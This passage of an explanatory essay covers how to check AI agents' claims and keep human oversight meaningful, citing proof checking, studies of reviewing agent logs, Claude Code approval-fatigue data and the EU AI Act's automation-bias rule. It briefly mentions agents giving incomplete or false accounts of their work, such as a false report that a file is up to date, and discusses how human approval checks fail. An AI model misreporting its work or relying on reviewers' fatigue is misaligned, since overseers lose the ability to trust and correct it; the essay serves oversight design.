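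Sutherland also recorded that older versions of two checkers "declined" the proof because they didn't support one of its features. He listed this separately from a rejection, and that distinction serves the same purpose as the "unsure" answer that Street recommends.

Mathematicians also didn't need to understand the proof to be sure that the theorem was true. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation for human readers, and the 265-page draft of 22 November still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

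#### Evidence for everyday claims

Few claims at work are as precise as a theorem, but some come close. A company can have software search each of the 15 files for a call to the new function and keep the task open until it finds all 15. This would expose the missing call even if nobody suspected it. Because the software checks against a list of required results, it would also guard against omissions, which none of Litvak's systems caught.

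Someone still has to confirm that the search tests what the manager meant, because a file could contain the call in a section that never runs. The agent that passed 225 tests had good evidence, but not quite for the claim that mattered, since it delivered its work to the wrong location.

Giving people more to read is a poor substitute for a check like this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review an agent's record of its work. Participants who used a conventional display, a long list of steps and summaries, missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

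### What survives routine use?

Even a required check can turn into a habit of clicking "approve". By default, Claude Code used to ask developers for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or told the system to stop asking about a whole class of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

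To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. Some of that fall could be because testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. But it also fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

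An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed only six that they had stopped. Adding the testers' decisions to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial setting, where a dangerous command could not harm anything of their own. And the experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result is still strong evidence that frequent requests for approval are a poor safeguard, because the testers could have seen the danger just by reading the command. A false statement that a file is up to date would be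 much harder to spot by reading.

Users were less casual about plans than about permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. They may often have preferred another approach rather than found a mistake, but they must at least have considered the plans they rejected. Plans come up less often than permission requests and concern something the user cares about and understands. This suggests saving human approval for a few important decisions and leaving routine commands to software. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions that involve high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

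The effort needed to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If reviewers can accept an AI's claim with one click but must explain a rejection in writing, they will therefore tend to accept. Requiring evidence for either answer, such as the line number where the reviewer found the function call, would stop acceptance from being the easier choice and leave a record that an auditor could sample.

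### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under paragraph 4(b), providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This obligation doesn't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Many everyday uses, including a programming agent's report to a manager, will usually fall outside these categories.

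Where the rule does apply, awareness alone may not achieve much because, like a standing notice, it doesn't show an overseer which outputs are wrong. Awareness is also hard to measure, but a company that plants errors can report what share of them its overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

Overseers could also become too suspicious. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, warns that measures against automation bias could lead people to discount an AI's correct outputs, and that providers may have an incentive to encourage this in order to comply. It adds that too much suspicion may suit the purpose of human oversight better than too much trust. That is more convincing when a person reviews the case again after rejecting an output than when the rejection denies a job to an applicant the system had rightly recommended.
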